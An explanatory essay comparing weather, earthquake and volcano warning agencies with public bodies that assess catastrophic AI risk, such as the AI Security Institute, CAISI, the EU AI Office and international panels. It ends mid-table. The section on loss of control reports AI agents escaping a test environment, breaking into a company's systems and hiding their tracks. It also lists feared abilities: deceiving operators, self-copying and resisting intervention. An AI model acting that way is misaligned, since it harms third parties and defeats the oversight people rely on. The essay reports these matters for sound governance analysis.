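# What weather, earthquake and volcano warning agencies teach about public bodies that assess catastrophic AI risk

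## How official hazard warnings work, and which public bodies assess AI risk

Hazard agencies are public bodies that monitor a natural danger, such as storms, earthquakes or eruptions, and issue official forecasts or warnings about it. The UK's Met Office dates from 1854 and the US weather service from 1870, so the oldest agencies have been publicly right or wrong for well over a century. Publicly funded AI risk assessors, which test or study advanced AI and report on its dangers, are much younger. The British government set up the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper published by what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), expressed the hope that the institute's tests would "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning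 risks".

In weather and geology, a warning is an official statement that a danger is likely enough for people to consider protecting themselves. It helps only if someone receives it, believes it and has the means to act on it, so an early warning system involves much more than instruments.

### The warning chain

The United Nations definition of an early warning system covers monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes these as a chain. It starts with observation, moves to forecasts of the weather, the resulting hazard and the harm that hazard will do, and ends with a warning and a decision. An evaluation of the outcome should follow. The weakest link largely determines how well the whole chain works, so poor communication can waste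 an excellent forecast.

The flood in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021 went through all of these stages. Germany's federal weather service ran the radar and the weather models, and it warned of extreme rain in the region. An agency of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate was responsible for forecasting river levels from rainfall. By the middle of the afternoon of 14 July, it was forecasting more than five metres at the village of Altenahr, where the highest level on record was about 3.7. The power to evacuate belonged to a third body, the district administration, which told people to leave at around eleven that night, and then only those within 50 metres of the river. By then the water had wrecked villages upstream. More than 130 people died in the valley.

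Reichstein and colleagues note that the weather forecast and warning were timely and correct. The failures came in predicting what the rain would do, and then in acting on those predictions. A few weeks earlier, similar weather had hit north-eastern Germany and done almost no damage, because the land there is flatter and its sandy soil soaks up rain faster. Officials could therefore tell little from a correct rainfall figure about which houses would flood. Even the models that simulate the flow of water partly failed, because they left out the debris that the flood carried.

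In other disasters, the warning chain failed at different points. Tropical cyclone Rai intensified unexpectedly in the hours before it reached the Philippines in late 2021, which left little time to start protective work. In Libya, television forecasters predicted the landfall of Storm Daniel at least four days ahead, but more than 4,300 people died in the floods. Reichstein and colleagues are sure that poor communication contributed to that toll, though they do not consider it the only cause. Some weather services now try to communicate better by describing expected impacts ("roads will flood") instead of physical quantities. Early studies suggest that this makes little difference to outcomes, because people still do not learn what to do.

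Review is the step that agencies most easily neglect. After the Ahr flood, a committee of the state parliament spent years reconstructing who knew what and when. In 2023 Germany introduced a system that sends alerts to every mobile phone in a threatened area. Even with good records, it is difficult to work out what a warning achieved, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. An evacuation also changes the danger by moving people out of their houses and onto crowded roads.

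### Four outcomes and two formulas

For any hazard, a forecaster's decision to warn or stay silent has four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by the event. A missed event is one that happens without an adequate warning. A false alarm is a warning that the event does not follow, and a correct silence is a day with neither a warning nor an event. The invented numbers below are for an agency that decides once a day for 1,000 days whether to warn of a flood.

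| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 hits | 60 false alarms |
| No warning | 10 missed events | 890 correct silences |

Two ratios summarise the record:

Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + missed events) = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60

The first ratio is the share of floods that had a warning, while the second is the share of warnings that were not followed by a flood. This agency catches four floods in five, yet most of its warnings are false alarms. A spokesman could accurately cite the first fact and a critic the second. A third figure, with the confusingly similar name "false alarm rate", divides false alarms by the number of days without a flood. Here that is 60 ÷ 950, or about 6 per cent, which sounds far better than 60 per cent.

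An agency with the same instruments and skill can improve one ratio only by worsening the other. Suppose the forecasters become more cautious, warn on 200 days instead of 100, and now catch 48 of the 50 floods. The probability of detection rises to 0.96, but 152 of the 200 warnings are false alarms, so the false alarm ratio rises to 0.76. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people do with the warnings and on the cost-loss rule, under which protection is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

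The percentage of forecasts that prove correct is a poor measure of skill when the event is rare. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, reported that 96.6 per cent of his experimental tornado forecasts were correct. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2 per cent. Finley had correctly forecast 28 tornadoes and missed 23, with 72 false alarms, which gives a probability of detection of 0.55 and a false alarm ratio of 0.72. Those results were respectable for the 1880s, but the overall percentage did not show them.

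No AI catastrophe has happened, so the left-hand column of the table is empty, the probability of detection is undefined (zero divided by zero), and any warning whose period has run out counts as a false alarm. Using the table also means assuming that a warning does not affect whether the event occurs. That assumption is sound for a hurricane but may not be for an AI model, because a developer who heeds a warning can withhold the model. If that prevented a disaster, the warning would be recorded as a false alarm.

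### The hazard agencies

The National Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Congress funds it through the annual budget. NOAA's leadership chooses the Weather Service's director, who is usually a career official. The president appoints the head of NOAA with the Senate's consent. Forecasters in more than 120 local offices issue warnings of tornadoes, floods and hurricanes without needing a politician's approval. They cannot order evacuations, which are the responsibility of governors, mayors and county officials.

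The US Geological Survey, in the Department of the Interior, is also funded by Congress, but the president nominates its director and the Senate confirms the nominee. Federal disaster law makes it responsible for warning of earthquakes, eruptions and landslides, though it doesn't give orders either. For volcanoes, it uses alert levels, a published scale of how dangerous conditions are now. For earthquakes, it can do less. It sends alerts on the West Coast seconds before strong shaking arrives, and after a large earthquake it publishes the probability of aftershocks, a form of what seismologists call operational earthquake forecasting.

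Britain's Met Office is an executive agency, so it runs its own affairs inside a government department. It earns its income by selling services, and the government is by far its largest customer. Its sponsoring department appoints the chief executive through a civil service competition. That department was DSIT until July 2026, when the prime minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments. The Met Office's yellow, amber and red warnings combine how likely the weather is with how much harm it could do. In England the Environment Agency issues the flood warnings, so two bodies can be involved in assessing the same storm.

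In Japan, a single agency handles more of the chain. The Japan Meteorological Agency covers weather, earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes, and Japanese law generally forbids anyone else to issue warnings about them. The national budget funds the agency, and the minister for land, infrastructure and transport appoints its director-general. Municipal mayors decide on evacuation, but the agency's five volcanic alert levels come very close to instructions, because it works out in advance with local authorities what each level will require, and level 5 is labelled "evacuate".

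Italy splits the same work among several bodies. The National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV) runs the seismometers and studies the data. The research ministry provides most of INGV's money, and its minister appoints INGV's president. Some money also comes from the Civil Protection Department, which answers to the prime minister. The prime minister appoints a panel of scientists, the Major Risks Commission, to advise the department. The commission has no instruments and cannot order anything. The department sets the alert levels for Italy's volcanoes after hearing from INGV and the commission, and mayors, regions or the national government take the practical measures.

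New Zealand's geological service, GNS Science, merged in July 2025 with the national institute for water and atmospheric research to form Earth Sciences New Zealand. The new body is a state-owned company. Of these agencies, it is the closest to an arm's-length body, meaning one that government funds but that is protected from day-to-day direction by ministers. Ministers appoint the board, and the board appoints the chief executive. Much of the money for its monitoring network, GeoNet, comes from the Natural Hazards Commission, the state's disaster insurer, which itself needs to know about earthquakes. The service's volcanologists set the volcanic alert level. A separate emergency agency issues tsunami warnings on the advice of other scientists at the service, and landowners and local authorities decide who may go near a volcano.

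None of these bodies can order a general evacuation. They differ much more in how close their heads are to ministers and in whether they speak to the public or to another official.

### What catastrophic AI risk covers

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass deaths, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Many real harms from AI fall outside this definition. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities. That fault is serious, but it is more a matter for a medical regulator than for a public warning system.

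The first main route to catastrophe is misuse. Someone who wants to do great harm may lack the knowledge, staff or patience, and an AI model could supply them. The usual examples are an engineered virus, a chemical weapon and a cyber-attack on the systems a country depends on. In *AI Security Institute*, the ministerial statement that renamed AISI, Kyle (2025) put chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks at the centre of the institute's work. Assessors try to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. They also watch how quickly such abilities spread. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the lag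 is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

Loss of control is the other main route, and the more disputed one. It happens when an AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The abilities that DSIT wanted the institute to look for in 2023 included deceiving human operators, copying itself without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. DSIT also mentioned AI that helps to build more powerful AI, since progress could then become too fast for people to supervise. In the summer of 2026, according to Rough, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal test, reached the internet, broke into the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it shows that several of the abilities on the 2023 list can appear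 together outside a laboratory exercise.

Some people add a third route, in which AI concentrates power in very few hands. The minister Michelle Donelan mentioned it in passing in her foreword to AISI's founding paper. Experts agree that hurricanes exist, but they still disagree about what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and what would reduce them. AI also differs from hurricanes because companies own it. As Donelan wrote in the same foreword, AI is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us". A company can stop the danger at its source, but it often also controls the evidence a public assessor needs.

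### The AI bodies in December 2026

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced the move along with the redistribution of DSIT's work, though AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent at the end of November. The institute has no statute and no separate legal existence, so its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, hold their posts inside a department that ministers run. They can write directly to the prime minister, as they did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI; she is now its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to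 Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Treasury funds the institute, which has more money than any comparable body is known to have. It employs over 100 technical staff, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million. AISI tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and gives advice. DSIT said at the outset that AISI would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Britain has passed no law on frontier AI since then, so companies still decide whether to release their models and, for the most part, who can have access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed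 them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Unlike a weather service observing a storm, AISI can be denied access to what it studies, either by the companies themselves or at a foreign government's request.

The American counterpart, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Like the National Weather Service, it is part of the Department of Commerce, where it sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It writes guidance and tests models under voluntary arrangements with their developers, but it cannot block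 a release.

Who runs CAISI is less clear. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman had led NIST for only a few weeks. Meanwhile, the news site The Information reported that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly, and that by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House (cited in Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff were to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would politicise the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre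 prominence and money.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. On 24 November it did ask for public comment on draft guidance about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But that guidance explains how to test systems and doesn't report test results, so it is more like a manual on reading seismographs than an earthquake bulletin.

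The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that neither of these bodies has. The Commission funds it from the EU budget and appoints its head. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a set threshold of training computation, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or take it off the European market, and fine its provider. The same institution therefore monitors and assesses risks and decides how to respond, while none of the hazard agencies above combines all three roles.

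The Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to work alongside the office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. This alert is the closest thing in AI law to an official hazard warning, although it goes to the regulator rather than the public. The office must then decide whether and how to respond.

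Two other bodies assess the state of knowledge but do not test models. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts write it, advised by a panel of nominees from about 30 countries and several international organisations, and AISI provides the secretariat. The report describes evidence but does not recommend policies. Governments use it. Kyle cited the 2025 edition when he told parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

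The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members, the Assembly appoints them for three years, and they elect their own co-chairs. The UN secretariat supports the panel's work. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Governments can learn from a yearly report that a danger is growing, as they can from a seismic hazard map, but the report comes too seldom to warn them about a model that a company plans to release next week.

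## Three proposals for where the assessor should sit

Some sceptics don't want any public body to issue warnings of AI catastrophe. People who do want one disagree about where it should sit. Some favour an expert unit inside government that advises ministers but does not regulate. Others want a body set up by law with power over AI companies, and a third group wants a panel of scientists that no single government controls. People have argued about this more in Britain than in most countries, because Britain has the oldest and best-funded assessor but still has no law on frontier AI.

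### An expert unit inside government

The British government chose this design for AISI in 2023, partly because ministers understood the technology much less well than the companies did and could hardly write sensible rules for it. The companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, to no common standard, and DSIT pointed out that nobody outside could verify the results. A unit of specialists could start learning at once, whereas a regulator would have needed to know already what to require.

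DSIT also argued that only governments could run tests such as checking whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Testers need to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and states guard that knowledge closely. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limit what companies tell one another. DSIT hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary, collecting information from each firm and passing on whatever was safe to share. This design relies on firms being more candid with an adviser than with an inspector who could fine them.

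The clearest advantage in the record is access to ministers. On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They warned that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise it if development continued unchanged, though they stressed their uncertainty. They added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He also asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

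Less dramatic findings follow the same route. In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that, by AISI's measurements, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is more than a fivefold increase per year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, used the figure to explain why the government was worried about AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions. The recent incidents he described included one that AISI itself had reported.

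Defenders also point out that the unit was set up quickly. The government appointed a chairman for AISI's forerunner, a taskforce, in June 2023, and the institute existed by November. Legislation is much slower. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that ministers proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019. They later gave the job to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. The act became law in October 2023, and its first main duties on companies took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the proposal. An AI law on that timetable would start to bind companies several generations of models after ministers announced it.

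In its first two years, the unit studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting first-rate technical staff into government for less than the private sector would pay. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the unit's free testing software. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

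Most weather services sit inside government too, and the Met Office is probably the closest parallel. It belonged to the Ministry of Defence until 2011. In June 1944 James Stagg, a Met Office forecaster, was General Eisenhower's chief meteorological adviser. Stagg could recommend delaying the Normandy landings by a day because, unlike an outside forecaster, he knew when they were planned and how much wind and cloud the ships and aircraft could tolerate.

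The resemblance is weaker when it comes to speaking in public. The Met Office issues a red warning on its own authority, and by the following evening everyone can see whether the storm came. The AI Security Institute's letter appeared on the web page of the prime minister's office because he asked for its release. An adviser in that position is exposed to political pressure over what is published and when. The institute's secret knowledge makes it useful to ministers, but outsiders have trouble checking its work because it withholds some of its methods and research aims as too sensitive to publish.

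Its supporters worry most about access to models, which depends on the developers' consent. After the White House's request to American laboratories in September 2026, 17 days passed before access resumed. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model. A 17-day delay matters far more to a body that wants to examine models before their public release than to a research programme, because a company may give that body only a few weeks.

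Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire AISI and accept that it can no longer count on early access to models. They propose that it rely less on this access. It could help build a British industry of independent testing firms, and set the standard those firms must meet before they assess AI for power stations or hospitals. It could also do more research on verification, which means checking what a developer is doing without taking the developer's word for it, and on tracing which AI agent did what. These are sensible uses for the staff, but only verification could do much to restore the early access an adviser needs to warn anyone about a dangerous model in time, and verification is still mostly a research problem.

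### A body set up by law

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the system should no longer be based on voluntary access. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that a company may decline to show the institute a new model or to disclose an incident. If the company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe, the company's view prevails. AISI can take its concerns to a minister, but the minister has no power over the release either.

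The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that the government has not defined which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, so a tester who measures a dangerous ability has no official threshold to compare it with. River forecasters, by contrast, know the height at which the water will come over the bank.

Five of the gaps concern what the state can find out. The state has no legal right to examine a model, and nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a product, and they do not have to report incidents. Employees who want to reveal a danger have too little protection. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already raised incident reporting with the government after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the House of Commons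 letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Burnham has since promised to pass a cyber security bill that would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. That duty is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers, so it would reveal more about who was attacked than about whose AI carried out the attack.

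Three gaps concern control. First, the committee wants stronger rules on training, containment and companies' internal use of their own models. The OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test, which rules that applied only from release would not have covered. Second, no British authority can restrict or halt the deployment of a model. Third, safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, chiefly those of open-weight models. The remaining gap is liability, since people harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress.

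A regulator alone would not close all ten. The committee proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies attached, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Its members think that the government, answerable to parliament, should decide which risks society should accept, and that scientists should inform those decisions but not make them.

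The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI, whose success it attributes to the cooperation of companies and the ability to attract talent. Engineers at a laboratory may talk freely to researchers who are trying to understand the same model, but they will probably talk less freely, and with a lawyer present, if those researchers can stop the launch. Separation also means that the people who measure a danger have no earlier licensing decision of their own to defend.

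The Netherlands had a comparable division of labour for the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in the province of Groningen. The national weather institute, KNMI, recorded the tremors. A separate regulator, the State Supervision of Mines, oversaw the gas company, and the economics minister decided how much gas it could extract. After a magnitude 3.6 earthquake damaged houses in August 2012, the regulator advised the minister to cut production as quickly and as far as was realistic. The minister commissioned more research first, and in 2013 the field produced more gas than it had for decades. Regular extraction ended only in October 2023. The separation produced sound measurements and blunt advice, but it failed the residents because the regulator could only advise on how much gas to extract, and the minister who decided belonged to a government that earned billions from the gas.

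The committee's members want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous model, and they also want elected politicians to decide what risk is acceptable. Both are possible if parliament sets the threshold in advance and the regulator applies it. If ministers have to approve each halt, the new body will have roughly the authority that the Dutch regulator had in 2013.

The campaign group ControlAI proposed instead to make AISI itself the regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, drafted when DSIT still existed, would have made AISI legally independent under that department and put it in charge of a licensing system. A developer would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. To get the licence, the developer would have to show how it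 would reduce the model's risks and shut it down if it became unacceptably dangerous. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic if they added no significant new capability.

Data centres would need a third kind of licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI processor of 2023, can do that. The two thresholds fit together oddly at first sight:

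10²⁵ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years

A data centre at the licensing threshold would therefore have to run at full capacity for more than three years to train a model at the licensing threshold. ControlAI set the data centre threshold far below what a frontier developer uses so that the regulator would know about computing power that somebody might combine or rent out in pieces. Operators would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. The drawback is that an AI safety regulator would oversee a great many ordinary data centres.

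An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. Some abilities would be forbidden in models of any size, including general intelligence beyond the human level and escape from a designated environment. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. This ban was fairly speculative when AI contributed little to its own development. By November 2026, AISI's directors were describing an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models, so the ban would now outlaw a normal practice at the leading laboratories, as its supporters would say it should.

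A single body appeals because nothing gets lost between the person who sees the danger and the person who can act. In the Ahr valley, hours passed between one office's flood forecast and another's evacuation order. ControlAI's board would have had the testers in the same organisation. The Commons committee keeps the jobs apart because of the disadvantages of combining them. AISI's founders had seen those disadvantages too, and from the beginning DSIT ruled out giving AISI any responsibility for release decisions.

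England's Environment Agency is the hazard agency most like the body that ControlAI wanted. Parliament created it by statute, and it issues flood warnings and enforces the safety law on large reservoirs. Reservoirs are a useful comparison because they are dangers that somebody built, owns and profits from. The law requires owners to have an independent engineer inspect them, much as the Commons committee wants independent checks on what AI companies claim. Such laws help, but they do not always work in time, even in dam engineering, which is far older and better understood than AI. In August 2019, nine months after an engineer's inspection, part of the spillway at Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire collapsed, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. An independent review blamed poor design and intermittent maintenance.

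Another parliamentary committee came to favour a regulator for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, took evidence for more than a year on deepfakes, facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and software that picks out workers for discipline. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found that many regulators had some responsibility for AI but none coordinated the rest. It also found that developers could pass legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that used their systems, which were often less able to spot a fault. The committee called for an AI bill and a single new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, described a regulator "with teeth" that would cover the whole supply chain. Rijo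 (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the committee made 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers themselves to look for and prevent harm.

This regulator would be a very different assessor of catastrophic risk from the one ControlAI described. Most of its cases would involve harms already happening to identifiable people, who can complain. Because nobody can yet complain of an AI catastrophe, work on that risk would have to compete for staff and attention inside a large organisation. The Environment Agency manages to issue flood warnings as well as sell fishing licences, but its flood forecasters have rivers to watch every day and floods to deal with most winters. Ritchie and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a regulator only for the development of the most advanced AI. It would be "principles-based", meaning that the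 law would state the aims and leave the methods to be worked out as the technology changed.

One problem with legislation, which the Commons committee acknowledges, is that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain can make rules for any model sold in Britain, but an American company could respond by selling it somewhere else first. British users could get an open-weight model from China even if a British regulator objected to it. Ritchie and colleagues say that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape a market, and China's economic weight. A legal right to inspect models might even leave AISI worse off, if companies that now cooperate voluntarily began to do only what the law required.

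The committee replies that domestic law and an international convention have to advance together, and it wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to start on the convention. Part of the case for a British regulator therefore depends on negotiations with governments that have shown little wish to be bound. But the regulator would have real powers from the first day over companies with staff, offices and customers in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and few large developers would readily give up a market of nearly 70 million people.

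Ministers have not chosen among these proposals. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Commons committee's chair, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained that senior officials had admitted there was still no decision on how or when to act. Burnham's announcements at the end of November strengthened AISI's advisory role but did not change its legal status. He asked the companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

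### A panel that no single government controls

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). About a week later Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global expert panel on the same model. His proposal became the International AI Safety Report, and the UN set up its own scientific panel in 2025.

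Supporters of such panels argue that countries will not agree on how to limit a danger until they agree that it exists, and that each has reason to doubt a rival's assessment. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, welcomed it as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests may have been sound, but a reader in Beijing had little reason to think so. A report written by scientists from dozens of countries, under their own names, is harder to dismiss as one country's trade policy. Such panels also give a voice to countries that have no frontier developer or testing institute but would suffer in any catastrophe.

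A panel's independence from governments depends on who picks its members and who approves its text. The two AI panels differ from the IPCC and from each other in these respects.

The IPCC has 195 member governments. They and some observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects among the nominees. For the assessment now in progress, it chose 664 people from 3,771 nominations. The authors are unpaid. They read what other scientists have published and judge how much confidence it deserves, but do no new research for the panel. Experts and governments then comment on the drafts, and the authors have to respond to each comment. The 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 comments.

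Approval is the last step and the most unusual. Government delegates meet for a week or more and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them. Afterwards, no government can easily disown what it has agreed to. In 2021 the delegates, including those of the large oil exporters, approved the statement that human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the planet, keeping its substance and almost all of its wording.

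The International AI Safety Report gives governments a much smaller role. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers he assembled have the final say over the content. The countries' nominees on the advisory panel can comment on drafts but cannot veto any of the text. When the writers disagree about the evidence, they can describe the disagreement instead of resolving it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and Bengio published it anyway. Under the IPCC's rules, a determined American delegation could have held up the summary. But American officials are free to ignore a text they never approved.

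At the UN, governments have more influence over the membership. More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. The secretary-general's list balanced regions and sexes and included no more than two people of any one nationality. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, and the Assembly does not edit their report line by line. Governments discuss it afterwards at a global meeting on AI policy. The panel can therefore claim a mandate from most of the world's governments, but not their endorsement of its findings.

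Critics have long complained that the IPCC's procedure makes it cautious. Governments cause some of this caution directly. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures from a summary that had grouped countries' emissions by national income, because several governments feared the grouping would count against them in climate negotiations. The data stayed in the underlying chapters, which far fewer people read.

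Scientists can also be cautious in a subtler way. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It stated in the text that this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because it did not think scientists understood the process well enough to put a number on it. Still, most people remembered the range, which excluded what they had most reason to fear. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because their profession punishes exaggeration more than understatement.

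The record is mixed. One chapter of the same 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which greatly exaggerated the danger and had no proper source. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010, after it had done the panel considerable damage. And in 2021 the governments did approve a sentence saying that, with very high emissions, a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. A consensus report can include a remote and terrible possibility if it describes that possibility separately from the most likely range.

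An AI panel needs that technique more than the IPCC does, because AI experts still disagree about whether extreme risks exist, while climate scientists disagree about how large they are. A panel that reported only what all its members accepted might leave out loss of control altogether. This could happen even if governments had no veto, since the pressure would come from colleagues. Bengio's practice of setting out disagreements is a reasonable defence, but a minister who reads that experts disagree may conclude that nothing needs to be done yet.

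The nearest equivalent among natural-hazard institutions is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which more than 20 states own jointly. It runs some of the world's best weather models and passes the results to national services, which issue the warnings. No single government directs it, and it has earned its reputation by publishing accurate forecasts several times a day. It also has supercomputers and a constant supply of observations from satellites, ships and aircraft. The AI panels have no laboratories and no right to examine models, so they depend on what companies, universities and national institutes choose to publish. When CAISI stopped releasing its results on particular systems, the international panels and everyone else lost that evidence.

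The objection that panels are too slow is the one their supporters have done most to answer. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, which suits a danger that develops over decades. Bengio's team reports about once a year but found that too slow, so it issued two shorter updates between editions, in October and November 2025. Even updates that frequent would not have helped in the week when OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet.

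Better methods would help a panel more than better procedure, but they don't exist yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on what a state-of-the-art estimate of AI risk should look like. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor may fail and attach a probability to each, but a general-purpose AI model's failures are hard to list in advance because it works in open-ended settings. The paper calls for independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different readers, and institutions that can maintain and revise risk models. Part-time volunteers who meet to write a report would struggle to keep models up to date. A permanent centre like the one in Reading could do it, but no group of governments has offered to pay for one.

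National governments also have some control over the panels. The British government, for example, could lose interest and withdraw the secretariat that AISI provides for Bengio's report. Some of the proposals could be combined. A country could keep its expert unit, give a regulator power over companies and send its best scientists to an international panel. The Commons committee's combination of AISI, a regulator and a convention comes close to that. The disagreements are mostly about which body should have the scarce experts, the access to models and the final say.

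| | Advisory unit in government | Regulator separate from AISI | AISI as the regulator | International panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | AISI's founders in DSIT | Commons business and science committee | ControlAI | Suleyman and Schmidt; the founders of the two AI panels |
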